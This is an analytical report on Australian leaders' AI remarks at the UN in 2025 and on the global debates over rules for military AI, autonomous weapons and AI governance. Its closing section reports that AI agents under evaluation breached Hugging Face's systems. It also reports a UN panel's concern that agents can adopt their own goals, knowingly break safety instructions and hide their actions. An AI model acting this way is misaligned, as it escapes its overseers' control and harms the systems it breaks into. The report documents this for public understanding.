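# Anthony Albanese's remarks on artificial intelligence at the United Nations in September 2025

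## What Albanese said about AI in New York in September 2025

Anthony Albanese, prime minister of Australia since May 2022 and leader of the country's Labor Party, attended the United Nations General Assembly for the first time in September 2025. He spent about five days in New York and made only passing remarks there on artificial intelligence (AI). His foreign minister, Penny Wong, gave Australia's statement on AI in the Security Council that week. Albanese himself called for states to agree on global rules or standards for AI a year later, in September 2026.

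Heads of state and government gather in New York each September for the UN General Assembly's high-level week. In the Assembly's annual general debate, a representative of each country gives a speech, called the national statement, which usually sets out the government's view of the world. The Security Council, the UN's fifteen-member body for peace and security, sometimes holds an open debate, where countries outside the Council may also speak. Australia had no seat on the Council in 2025, so it could speak there about AI only in an open debate.

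People who talk about governing AI often use the word "guardrails" to mean limits on how anyone builds or uses the technology. Those limits may be laws, agreed standards or voluntary commitments by companies, so a call for guardrails is vague unless the speaker says which kind they want.

### From arrival to the investor speech

AI was not among the stated aims of the trip. Albanese's office published its plan for the week on 20 September, the day he left Australia. *International visit* (2025), in the government's archive of prime ministers' speeches, releases and press remarks, PM Transcripts, lists his aims as promoting investment in renewable energy and manufacturing, sharing Australia's experience in protecting children online, and presenting its action on climate change. When he landed in New York, reporters at a short, informal press conference asked what he hoped would come out of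 the week, and he talked about peace, alliances and the social media ban (PM Transcripts, *Doorstop*, 2025).

The focus then moved to Palestine, which Australia recognised as a state on 21 September. The decision took up most of the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2025) with Wong that morning. The next day, in *Address to two state solution conference* (2025), Albanese argued for recognition and did not mention technology.

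Albanese first mentioned AI in New York on 23 September, in a speech to investors at the offices of Macquarie, an Australian financial group. In *Invest in a Future Made in Australia* (2025), he said that Australia has the rare earths, a group of metals, that are essential for high-tech manufacturing, defence, the digital economy, AI, data centres and clean energy. The speech was mostly about clean energy, and he mentioned AI only as one of these markets for Australian minerals. He also said that Google, Microsoft and Amazon were expanding in Australia, in areas including cloud computing and quantum technology, but did not connect this to AI.

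Nobody raised AI at the press conference straight afterwards, transcribed in PM Transcripts' *Press conference* (2025). Reporters wanted to talk about Donald Trump, who had told the General Assembly that morning that climate change was a con job. When one journalist asked for the main point of the next day's national statement, Albanese replied that Australia was a middle power (a state with diplomatic influence that is not a great power) and that it punched above its weight.

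### Children, algorithms and deepfakes

He came closer to the subject of AI on the morning of 24 September, when Australia hosted the event "Protecting Children in the Digital Age" at UN headquarters to promote its social media minimum age law. Parliament had passed the law in November 2024 with support from both main sides of politics. It was to raise the minimum age for opening a social media account from 13 to 16 from 10 December 2025, though younger teenagers would still have access to publicly available content.

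Anika Wells, Albanese's communications minister, used the word "guardrails" at this event, but Albanese did not. She opened the meeting by saying that algorithms have no moral compass and that "it is upon us to set guard rails" for children's safety. She went straight on to the minimum age, so the guardrail she meant was a law about social media platforms.

In *Protecting children in the Digital Age* (2025), Albanese described the age limit as a gift of three more years for children to get better at "spotting the fakes and the dangers" and to grow up shaped by real life and "not algorithms". He also mentioned deepfake pornography, which uses AI to put real people into sexual images, as one of the menaces that Australian parties tackle together. He did not use the term "artificial intelligence".

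How much of this is about AI is debatable. "Fakes" could mean machine-made images, but he used the word alongside advice about online followers and impossible standards, so he could equally have meant false profiles and flattering photographs. The algorithms, which choose the posts each user sees, generally use machine learning, and a specialist would call them AI. But the age limit keeps younger teenagers' accounts away from those algorithms without changing how they work, and it does not stop someone from making a deepfake of a child who has no account. Albanese did not claim that it would, and he said the law wasn't foolproof.

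Albanese did not mention in his speech that AI was meant to help enforce the social media ban. According to *Australia's social media ban for teens praised at UN event*, a Reuters report in The Irish Times, Australia wanted platforms to estimate their users' ages with AI and behavioural data so that they would not have to verify everybody's age.

### The answer to reporters

Albanese made his fullest remark on AI at the UN when he and Wells took questions after the event. A journalist said that algorithms harm adults as well as children, and that some other countries were looking at a right to opt out of the algorithm in social media feeds. The journalist asked whether Albanese would consider this but did not mention AI, which Albanese raised himself.

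PM Transcripts' *Doorstop* (2025) from that morning records his full answer. Albanese called these issues "complex and difficult" and said the impact of AI was something "we're all grappling with". Cabinets around the world were looking at it, he said, just as businesses were looking at robotics and other changes. He said technology "can be liberating", but somebody has to examine it to make sure that "unintended consequences don't overwhelm the benefits". He said his government would continue to examine the issues and work through them, then passed the question to Wells.

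Taken literally, the answer commits him only to examining the issue further. He neither accepted nor rejected the opt-out, and he mentioned no bill, regulator or date. He spoke only of national cabinets and businesses, each looking into the matter for itself. Although he was at the UN, he did not suggest that it or any group of states should do anything about AI. He did not argue for common rules, though "cabinets right around the world" could be heard as the start of such an argument. Even on social media, which he called a global issue in the same press conference, he offered other countries a national law to watch and learn from.

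The standard Albanese proposed, that AI's harms should not overwhelm its benefits, is also loose because it allows a good deal of harm as long as the benefits are larger. He spoke only of unintended consequences, although people deliberately make deepfake pornography, which he had brought up that same morning.

A few minutes earlier, he had been much firmer about social media. He told the same reporters that governments have a responsibility to set a framework of laws, and that the fact that some children will get around a law is no reason to say that "it's all too hard". Anyone who wanted Australia to regulate AI could have used that argument against his next answer, which began with how hard the subject was. The comparison is a little unfair, because the social media age limit was backed by a campaign of 127,000 parents, an act of parliament and a year of work by the eSafety Commissioner,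 Australia's online safety regulator. The AI remark was an improvised reply to a question about something else, and it would be a mistake to read it as a policy, including a policy of leaving AI alone.

Wells was more specific, saying that the age limit would take effect on 10 December and that the government would then respond to a review of the Online Safety Act. The important part there was a digital duty of care, a proposed legal duty on online platforms to prevent foreseeable harm to their users. She said it would capture much more of the "nebulous harm" that a restriction on 13- to 15-year-olds cannot reach.

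That partly answers the journalist's question, since a duty to users would protect adults as well. But an opt-out would let users choose whether to turn the feed off, while a duty of care would leave it running and make the platform responsible for the harm it causes. A government could adopt either one without the other, and Wells did not say what she thought of an opt-out. She also spoke only of platforms. The duty would presumably cover a harmful recommendation system on a social network, but whether it would cover a chatbot or the company that trained it depends on how the law defines a platform, which she did not discuss.

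### The national statement

Albanese had two climate engagements before his main speech. In *Climate Summit* (2025), he presented a UN meeting with Australia's new target of cutting emissions by 62 to 70 per cent from 2005 levels by 2035. At a New York Times conference, the moderator questioned him about his government's decision to let a large gas project run until 2070. *Anthony Albanese quizzed on Woodside's North West Shelf project* (Greene, 2025) reports his replies on gas, emissions targets and the Pacific, but no remark on AI.

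Albanese gave the national statement that evening, speaking for 19 minutes without naming AI. He came closest to the subject in *Australia's national statement* (2025) when he listed challenges facing the world. After dictators, invading tyrants and oppressive regimes, he listed autocracies "deploying new technology" to undermine trust in democracy, in institutions and between people. This could describe AI, which makes convincing false text, pictures and voices easy to produce, but it could also describe hacking or networks of fake accounts, and he gave no example to show which he meant. He proposed no remedy, and his next sentence was about intimidation at sea and in the air.

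In his speech, Albanese mentioned the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the Paris Agreement on climate change, the work against the spread of nuclear weapons, and a new declaration on protecting humanitarian workers that more than 100 countries had endorsed. AI would have fitted easily among these topics. Perhaps he left it out simply because Wong was dealing with it in the Security Council.

He did make one general argument that would suit a call for global rules on AI. He told the Assembly that the UN has endured because all its members built it, and that it would probably have failed if the great powers had built it alone. He said it gives middle powers and small nations a platform, and that this was why Australia was seeking a seat on the Security Council for 2029-30.

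Julie Bishop announced the bid in 2015 as foreign minister in the previous Coalition government, and Labor, then in opposition, criticised the date as unambitious, according to Ryan's *Australia's Albanese addresses UN on climate goals* (2025). The vote is due in June 2028. A seat would let Australia take part in all of the Council's discussions of AI for two years, without waiting for a meeting open to non-members. Albanese did not link the bid to AI in his speech, and his office did not mention AI in its list of what he had done at the UN, *Addressing world challenges at the United Nations General Assembly* (PM Transcripts, 2025).

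### London and Liverpool

Albanese said more about AI after he left New York. In London on 26 September, reporters pressed him about grievance politics and the rise of Reform UK, a populist party. He replied that serious politicians come up with solutions, some of which are really complex, and gave AI as an example. PM Transcripts' *Doorstop* (2025) records him saying that he hadn't seen anyone explain how to take all the benefits of AI and remove all the problems. He said society would have to talk it through, and that AI would change how society works and how the journalists in front of him did their jobs. He called dismissing AI as all bad a "cul de sac".

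He spoke at greater length and more frankly here than at the UN, but his position had hardly changed. He called for a debate and admitted that he had no answer himself. His warning against rejecting the technology outright was new.

Two days later, in *Address to UK Labour Conference* (2025), Albanese told delegates in Liverpool that with AI transforming their economies, they must stand up for secure jobs and fair wages. This was the closest he came on the trip to naming something governments should protect from AI. He also borrowed the phrase "white heat of technology" from Harold Wilson, the British prime minister of the 1960s and 1970s, and said it could forge new opportunities for working people. *'Problems can be solved'* (2025), a report from the news agency AAP published by Michael West Media, lists AI with climate change and housing among the large problems that he thought governments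 could help to solve.

Albanese said nothing further about AI in two television interviews from 28 September. In PM Transcripts' *Television interview* (2025) with the ABC's *Insiders*, he said it was important "that there be guardrails", but he was talking about the international rule of law and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In PM Transcripts' *Television interview* (2025) with Sky News, the closest topic to AI was a question about who should own TikTok.

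### The reception

The praise that week was for Australia's age limit for children's accounts. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told the children's event that she had been "inspired by Australia's example" and that Europe would be watching and learning, The Irish Times reported. Kyriakos Mitsotakis, the Greek prime minister, also spoke there, about his own country's experience. Both were responding to the Australian law, and Albanese had not presented them with a position on AI.

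Coverage of the national statement paid little attention to its line about autocracies and new technology. Ryan, writing for the ABC, led with climate change and contrasted the speech with Trump's attack on climate policy the day before. Most of the rest of the article covered the Security Council bid, Gaza, Ukraine and Iran, and Ryan noted that Albanese never said the word "Israel". The article mentioned the technology line once, in a list of threats. The Nightly's *Anthony Albanese hits back in UN speech* presented the address as a reply to Trump on green energy. The United Nations' official summary of the speech omits the technology line.

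## Australia's call for rules in the Security Council

Australian Foreign Minister Penny Wong told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that states should set rules for AI. She spoke in an open debate on AI and international peace and security, the main event of South Korea's month as Council president. She was stating the Albanese government's position but did not quote or mention Albanese.

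Wong spoke on the afternoon of Thursday 25 September. The Australian Foreign Minister's *Statement to the UN Security Council Open Debate* (2025) is dated 26 September, presumably because it was already Friday in Australia. The debate was due to open on the 24th, according to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and it continued in later sittings. The United Nations' video record, *Artificial Intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), lists Wong among the speakers on the afternoon of the 25th. The transcript of her sitting, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, supports that date. In it, Ukraine's foreign minister quotes what President Zelenskyy told the General Assembly "yesterday", and Zelenskyy spoke there on the 24th.

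### From fake images to nuclear weapons

In a speech of about 400 words, Wong listed AI's potential benefits in health, education, peacekeeping and other fields, then turned to false voices, fabricated images and the algorithms that spread them. She said people had once struggled to tell fact from propaganda but were now witnessing "a collapse of truth altogether", which could destabilise societies and deepen their divisions.

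That is too strong. A forged recording doesn't change what happened, though it makes it harder for people to find out, and for those who already distrust each other to agree. Wong gave no example of a society that fakes had destabilised. It is also unclear how the standards she then proposed would help, since people who set out to deceive are the least likely to follow them. A standard could bind the companies that make the tools, for instance by requiring them to label generated images, but she did not suggest this.

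She thought the use of AI in nuclear weapons and unmanned systems was a greater threat. She argued that human judgement, responsible leaders and human conscience had so far constrained nuclear warfare, but that AI "has no such concern, nor can it be held accountable".

History partly supports Wong's point. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and people have been in charge throughout. But people also decided to bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and later leaders may have held back from fear of retaliation as much as from conscience. Earlier in the same sitting, Singapore's foreign minister argued that deterrence itself assumes a human opponent with inhibitions and an instinctive value for life, which would support Wong's point even if leaders held back out of fear.

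Her point about accountability is less controversial. States in the long-running talks on autonomous weapons have already agreed that people cannot transfer accountability to machines, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. Holding someone to account after a nuclear war would do little good, so the value of accountability must lie mostly in giving a leader a reason to hesitate beforehand.

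The argument applies less well to unmanned systems. A nuclear launch is a single, rare decision made at the top of a government, while a drone war involves many targeting decisions by junior personnel. Eighty years without a nuclear attack are weak evidence about how those decisions are made.

Wong concluded that "decisions of life and death must never be delegated to machines". This follows only if such decisions need a conscience. Someone could reply that a machine that makes fewer mistakes than a soldier would kill fewer of the wrong people, and some governments count a lower error rate among the benefits of military AI. This reply is weak for nuclear weapons, because there have been too few nuclear attacks to test the machine on and a single mistake could be irreversible. It is stronger for defences that have only seconds to fire at an incoming missile. Wong did not say whether she meant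 to include those defences.

### A false alarm

Whether her principle would prevent a nuclear war started by mistake depends on what the AI does. Suppose a country's satellites pick up 1,000 suspicious flashes a year, all from harmless sources such as sunlight on cloud, fires and rocket tests. An AI program dismisses 999 of them and passes one to the duty officer as a possible attack. Suppose also that the chance of a real attack in any year is one in 1,000, and that the program would never miss it.

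Over a long period, the program would raise about 1,000 false alarms for each real one, so any given alarm would have about a 0.1 per cent chance of being real. Yet the program correctly dismisses 99.9 per cent of harmless flashes, and its makers could truthfully advertise that figure. An officer who took it to mean a 99.9 per cent chance of attack would overestimate the chance by a factor of about a thousand.

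The program might report a flash of sunlight as five missiles, twenty minutes away. If its only job is to filter warnings, people still decide whether to believe this one. They can ask why anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles, or wait to see if ground radar picks anything up. If the program also advises, it might recommend launching within eight minutes, before the missiles land, and the head of government could refuse. If the program decides, it launches before anyone can question the warning.

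Wong's principle clearly rules out the program that launches weapons but, as worded, allows the one that advises. It probably also allows the filter, which only selects what people see, though a leader who orders a launch based on a false picture has already lost much of their control.

Governments with nuclear weapons have made different pledges about what humans must control. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly took note of two of these pledges in resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*. China and the United States had affirmed human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". France and Britain had affirmed it for all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions, which seems to cover the filter and the adviser as well. Wong's sentence is closer to the Chinese and American wording.

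### The person who defers to the machine

Keeping a person in charge does little good if that person just does what the machine recommends. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement. The officer in the example, with a high accuracy figure on the screen and eight minutes to act, would be under strong pressure to follow the recommendation. The Assembly listed automation bias and shortened response times among its concerns in resolution 80/23.

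Malcolm Davis, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, raised a related problem in response to Wong's speech, in posts on X quoted by Greene in *Penny Wong warns AI-powered nuclear weapons could ‘challenge the future of humanity’*. Davis thought no state would let an AI launch nuclear weapons on its own authority. He worried instead that AI would speed up military operations until people could no longer manage them and stumbled into escalation. If he is right, Wong's principle forbids something no government intends to do and does not address the more likely danger. She did warn of "escalation without warning", but a ban on delegating the final decision to AI does not slow down the military operations that precede it.

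The best reply is that human control is a minimum that governments can build on. An officer who defers to the machine nine times in ten still stops one false launch in ten, while a fully automatic system stops none. Governments can make deference less likely by telling officers how rare real attacks are, drilling them on false alarms, and requiring confirmation from a separate sensor before anyone recommends a launch.

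Some governments have accepted part of this for military AI in general. *Pathways to Action* (REAIM, 2026), the outcome document of a summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, states that decision aids should support human judgement and not replace it. It also states that staff should train on a system before using it, so that they know its limitations, and that governments should take fatigue into account. However, these measures do not give people more time to respond to a missile, and Wong's statement contained no such detail. Her principle is a sensible minimum, but most of the protection would have to come from rules that she left for others to write.

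### How Australians received the speech

Australian coverage focused on nuclear weapons. Greene, in The Nightly, called the speech "chilling". Hollingworth (2025) opened *Penny Wong warns UN Security Council of the dangers of mixing AI*, an article on the trade site Cyber Daily, by writing that Wong had said AI must never be used in conjunction with nuclear weapons systems. She hadn't gone that far. Such a ban would cover AI that filters information or gives advice, as well as AI that launches weapons.

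Both reporters linked the speech to Australia's campaign for a Council seat, as Wong had herself. The campaign may help explain why she asked for so little, since a candidate needs the votes of two-thirds of the Assembly and has good reason to avoid specifics that divide it.

Greene quoted only one outside expert, Davis, and Hollingworth quoted none. Neither article included a response from the opposition. Greene added his own criticism that Albanese's government had not signed the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, although Albanese had committed Labor to doing so when he was opposition leader.

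### What Wong asked for

Wong said that states must together "set the rules and establish the norms", and that they needed standards to make the use of AI "safe, secure, responsible and ethical". She did not say whether the rules should be legally binding, who should write them or how anyone would check that states obeyed. She did not propose a treaty or a regulator. She also did not propose any limit on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, although Guatemala's foreign minister had suggested earlier in the sitting that the Council consider red lines for AI that improves or copies itself.

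She wanted the Council to lead by example, promote responsible behaviour by states, support confidence-building measures, such as sharing information to reassure rivals, and make sure peace operations use technology safely. This would be difficult for the Council on nuclear weapons, because its five permanent members all have them and each can veto its decisions.

Her only concrete commitments were to two efforts already under way. She praised the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started, and said Australia supported the General Assembly resolution that grew out of them.

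### The summits

The REAIM summits bring together governments, companies, academics and campaigners, and each has ended with a non-binding document for states to endorse. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, traces their decline. More than 50 countries, including China and the United States, endorsed the first document in The Hague in 2023. More than 60, including the United States but not China, endorsed the second in Seoul in 2024.

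The third summit was due to meet in September 2025, the month of Wong's speech, but the hosts postponed it to February 2026, when it met in A Coruña, Spain. Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, reported for Reuters that 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the joint declaration on the day, and that China and the United States did not. More signed later, and the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45 signatories, including Australia.

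Some delegates attributed the hesitation to tension between the United States and Europe. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described it as a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want responsible limits but are afraid to accept them if their adversaries do not. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some countries were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding document.

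An independent commission that the first summit had set up addressed Wong's main worry by recommending a legally binding agreement to keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. South Korea launched the commission's report at the same Council debate in which Wong spoke. She did not take up the recommendation, and the document that Australia endorsed in 2026 leaves it out. RSIS found the omission unsurprising, because nuclear-armed states do not want others to set conditions on their arsenals.

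### The resolution and what followed

Wong was referring to resolution 79/239, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, which the UN General Assembly adopted in December 2024 by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions. In it, the Assembly affirmed that international law applies to military AI from design to decommissioning. It also encouraged states to keep discussing the subject and asked the secretary-general to collect their views.

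The Assembly's resolution does not match Wong's speech well. It excludes civilian AI, including most of the fake content that Wong began with, and does not mention nuclear weapons. It mentions human judgement and control over the use of force only in its preamble, as an example of the safeguards states need. Wong was supporting a process for discussing military AI, which could lead to rules later.

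Secretary-General António Guterres published the report in June 2025, three months before Wong spoke. Bruun and colleagues note that only 31 states had sent in their views, compared with 73 for a similar report on autonomous weapons the year before. Guterres urged nuclear-armed states to agree that humans would make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and recommended a dedicated UN process on military AI.

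In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/58, which arranged three days of informal talks. Australia co-sponsored the resolution, which passed by 167 votes to 5, but the United States voted against it after supporting the 2024 text. Klare (2025) reported in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the American delegation feared a step towards "centralized control over a critical technology".

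The Assembly addressed nuclear weapons in a separate resolution, 80/23, adopted the same day, which demanded human control and oversight of the systems that command them. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Britain, France, Russia and the United States voted against it, and no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. Wong's principle therefore has wide support, but little from the governments that would have to apply it. Voting against the resolution did not necessarily mean opposing the principle, however, since Britain and France had already pledged human control in their own words.

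The informal talks took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, without the United States, and were required to produce only a "factual summary". Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that participants considered measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill. Russia opposed anything binding, and the only consensus was that more talks would be useful. Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, thought the exchanges could grow into a permanent forum that would set international norms, but expected that the great powers' reluctance would make this difficult.

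## Where governments disagreed about global rules

The great powers showed their reluctance to accept common rules from the first day of the Security Council debate, 24 September 2025, a day before Wong spoke. The United States rejected international control of AI outright. Many other governments asked for common rules, some because they feared weapons that choose their own targets, and others because they feared that a few rich countries would keep the technology to themselves. Wong supported common rules but did not take a position on most of the points in dispute.

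### The case for common rules

Secretary-General Guterres opened the debate by asking for human control over every use of force, not just nuclear weapons. He wanted a legally binding ban by 2026 on lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control. He also wanted "coherent global regulatory frameworks" to keep AI within international law from design to decommissioning.

According to the United Nations transcript of the sitting, he argued that governments had agreed on rules and built institutions before to deal with technologies that could destabilise societies, as with nuclear arms control and aviation safety. He thought AI was urgent because recent wars had become testing grounds for AI targeting, and because AI-enabled cyberattacks could knock out critical infrastructure in minutes.

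Military AI is much closer to arms control than to aviation, his other precedent. Aviation rules work well partly because no airline wants its planes to crash. In arms control, each side may gain by cheating while the other complies, so governments want a way to check on each other.

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who briefed the Council after Guterres, said that if trends continued, some AI systems could surpass most humans at most cognitive tasks in five to ten years. He added that scientists did not know how to design AI that would always follow instructions, so people might build systems more capable than themselves without being able to steer them. He feared that humans could permanently lose control of such systems. He said governments should plan for this even if the probability was small, though he did not claim it was likely.

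Bengio wanted international agreements because the danger crosses borders. He said those agreements need to be verifiable because countries may not trust each other, and that researchers were working on software and hardware to verify them. A government that can check on its rival can risk keeping its own promises, because it would find out about cheating in time to respond.

Verification looks more promising for the systems that worried Bengio than for the weapons Guterres wanted to ban. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months in buildings that use a lot of electricity, so inspectors have something to look for. But the difference between a drone that needs human permission to fire and one that doesn't may be a software setting, which an army could change right after an inspection.

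### The American case against central control

The American delegate told the Council that his government totally rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI. According to the UN's summary of the debate, he argued that the responsible spread of AI would raise productivity, empower individuals and revolutionise science. He said broad overregulation would stifle innovation, encourage centralisation and increase the danger of someone using AI "for tyranny and conquest".

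One argument that regulation leads to tyranny starts with the fact that complicated rules burden small companies more than large ones, so they tend to favour large ones. A government can control a few large companies more easily than thousands of small ones. A global regulator would add another point of control, and many of the governments with a say in it would not be democracies. Someone who reasons like this may accept that AI can do harm but think a world authority over it would be more dangerous than competition between companies and countries.

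This is a serious argument, and people on the other side share the fear behind it. Bengio put the concentration of power first among the three risks he described. Yejin Choi, a Stanford computer scientist who also briefed the Council, said that a handful of companies in a few countries built the most advanced models. Badly designed rules could well make this concentration worse, but it came about without a global regulator. Choi connected it to the industry's reliance on ever larger datasets and more computing power, which would stay expensive with or without rules.

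The United States also objected to control by international bodies, but that objection does not rule out direct agreements between governments. The United States and China had already agreed, without putting an international body in charge, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

### China, Africa and the fear of exclusion

Ma Zhaoxu, China's executive vice-minister for foreign affairs, wanted governments to reach a consensus on how to govern AI worldwide and to make its development more inclusive. This has a clear appeal for smaller countries, because rules that everyone helped to write are fairer than rules that a few rich countries draw up for the rest. But a call for consensus leaves open what states should agree on, and if every government must agree, any one of them could block the rules.

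African leaders were more specific about what they feared. Hassan Sheikh Mohamud, Somalia's president, warned of "digital colonialism", in which outsiders control the technology and data that African countries depend on. He wanted fair access to AI and clear global standards that every UN member helped write. Musa Timothy Kabba, Sierra Leone's foreign minister, said Africa had suffered after every critical invention, such as gunpowder. He asked for a global framework to limit the harm from a few countries and companies holding so much power.

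Algeria's foreign minister, Ahmed Attaf, said Africa has 18 per cent of the world's people but only 1 per cent of its data storage and processing capacity. The rest of the world therefore has about 22 times as much capacity per person. He said Africa was working to avoid being left behind but refused to become a "lab rat" for testing artificial intelligence.

These governments wanted both rules and resources, and they could easily get one without the other. A safety standard for frontier models would constrain American and Chinese companies, but it would not provide a data centre in Freetown or Mogadishu. If only the largest companies could afford to comply, the standard might widen the gap, which would be consistent with the American argument. Guterres wanted regulation to come with investment in skills, infrastructure and access to computing power. Wong touched on the problem when she offered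 Australia's experience of closing digital divides through partnerships in its region. She presented this as a reason to elect Australia to the Council, and did not propose any new help with AI.

### Who should set the rules

Panama's foreign minister, Javier Martínez Acha Vásquez, called for an international framework to regulate how people develop and deploy AI. Poland's president, Karol Nawrocki, thought the Security Council could lead on rules for AI in armed conflict. Britain's deputy prime minister, David Lammy, said the only way forward was "resilience", by which he meant learning to use the tools and building them safely into society. His two examples of Britain's work were a national research institute and an international scientific report, neither of which regulates AI.

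Foreign Minister Wong's statement that countries must set the rules together puts Australia closer to Panama than to the United States. But she did not name a body to write them or mention the two new bodies that Guterres had promoted to the Council the day before. Perhaps she left them out because she was talking mainly about weapons, which are outside one body's remit.

The General Assembly created both bodies in resolution 79/325, adopted on 26 August 2025. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and report every year on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. Its reports cover only non-military AI and must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", according to the Panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting where governments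 and others discuss the subject with the Panel's evidence available.

The Panel's *Preliminary Report*, published on 1 July 2026, warned chiefly that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It added that governments need evidence to regulate AI well, but that clear evidence may arrive too late to use. This is a difficulty for the Panel, whose job is to supply evidence, and it weakens the case for waiting until scientists agree.

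In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objected that the Panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who develop and train it. This matters for regulation because rules have to apply to someone. But Salvaggio acknowledged that the Panel's report attributes harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment, so governments could still tell from the report whom to regulate.

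The first Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that participants wanted to move from abstract ethics to concrete implementation, but the results it describes are abstract calls for adaptive governance, international cooperation and a smaller digital divide. The second Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027.

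The UN has therefore gained a shared source of evidence and a forum, which fall far short of both the centralised control that the United States rejected and the regulation that Guterres wanted. In *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), Brookings described the two leading AI powers as moving further apart that summer, which makes a stronger body unlikely for now.

### Whether the rules must bind

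Autonomous weapons were the main test of whether governments would accept binding rules. Guterres wanted a treaty, and Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, told the Council that the danger was immediate. He said autonomous munitions had already been used in fighting between India and Pakistan, both of which have nuclear weapons. He argued that AI makes it easier to start a war and leaves less time for diplomacy to stop one.

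Governments are most tempted to drop a voluntary promise during a war, when it matters, so there is a case for making the rule binding. The argument for a voluntary rule is that more governments will accept it, and sooner, but a weaker rule does not guarantee that the great powers will sign up. China and the United States both stayed out of the voluntary declaration on military AI in February 2026.

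Wong did not say whether she wanted binding or voluntary measures. "Norms" and "standards" are usually voluntary, while "rules" could be either. Her principle that people must never delegate life-and-death decisions to machines is close to the one behind Guterres's proposed ban, but she did not endorse the ban or mention a treaty on autonomous weapons.

Governments were already discussing lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. An expert group finished three years of work early on 5 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) described the group's final report as significantly watered down, but noted that a record number of states now supported negotiating binding rules. Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous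 weapons* reported that the states had also agreed on a text defining the weapons.

What Guterres's ban would cover depends on how governments define human control. Suppose an operator sends a drone to patrol a ten-kilometre square for an hour and destroy any tanks it finds. The drone then hits a tank that the operator never saw. A government could sign the ban and keep the drone if it counts the operator's instructions as human control, but not if it thinks a person must approve each target. Wong's principle doesn't settle this either, because it is unclear whether the operator or the drone decided to kill.

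In November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the convention's members start negotiating a rulebook. Australia did not sponsor the proposal, though a country can support binding rules without doing so. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while Russia, Israel and the United States opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Under the consensus rule, one objection would have been enough to block the proposal.

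The talks ended after four in the morning on 21 November, Geneva time. The members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, which commits them to work on a text but does not settle whether it will be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement but acknowledged that the glass could be half full or half empty. Guterres will miss his 2026 deadline and leaves office at the end of the year.

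Some observers want to move talks on autonomous weapons to a new forum where no single country can block a treaty. Governments did this with anti-personnel landmines in the 1990s, and most countries joined the resulting ban, but the United States, Russia and China never did. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could be strict and come fairly soon, but it would probably not cover the countries that make many of them. The current consensus rule keeps those countries in the talks but also lets them weaken the result.

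### Whether AI threatens humanity

The American delegate told the Council that "so-called 'existential risks'" were among the ideological fixations that endanger progress. An existential risk is a threat to humanity's survival or its long-term future. One can defend his view without claiming that the risk is zero. Regulation does harm now, such as by delaying a useful medicine, and a danger that nobody can measure could justify almost any amount of government control.

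Bengio answered that losing control of AI might be irreversible, so people could not count on learning from the mistake. Even a small chance of that justifies some precaution, but how much depends on how burdensome the precaution is. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand and someone who puts it at one in ten might both accept a safety test that imposes little burden, yet disagree about halting development.

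Evidence since then has given Bengio's view more support. In July 2026 the Panel found that the complexity of the tasks AI could handle was doubling every four to seven months, according to The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). At that rate, complexity grows three- to eightfold in a year.

That summer, while OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was evaluating AI agents, the agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 21 September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the breach. The Panel found that three conditions for losing control had come together outside a laboratory: a goal that people had not intended, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity, but the Panel worried more that current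 training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing.

Bengio co-chairs the Panel, so its conclusions are not wholly independent of his 2025 speech. But the breach happened regardless of his views, and it makes "ideological fixation" a poor description of the concern. The breach was not a catastrophe, though, and the Panel did not predict one.

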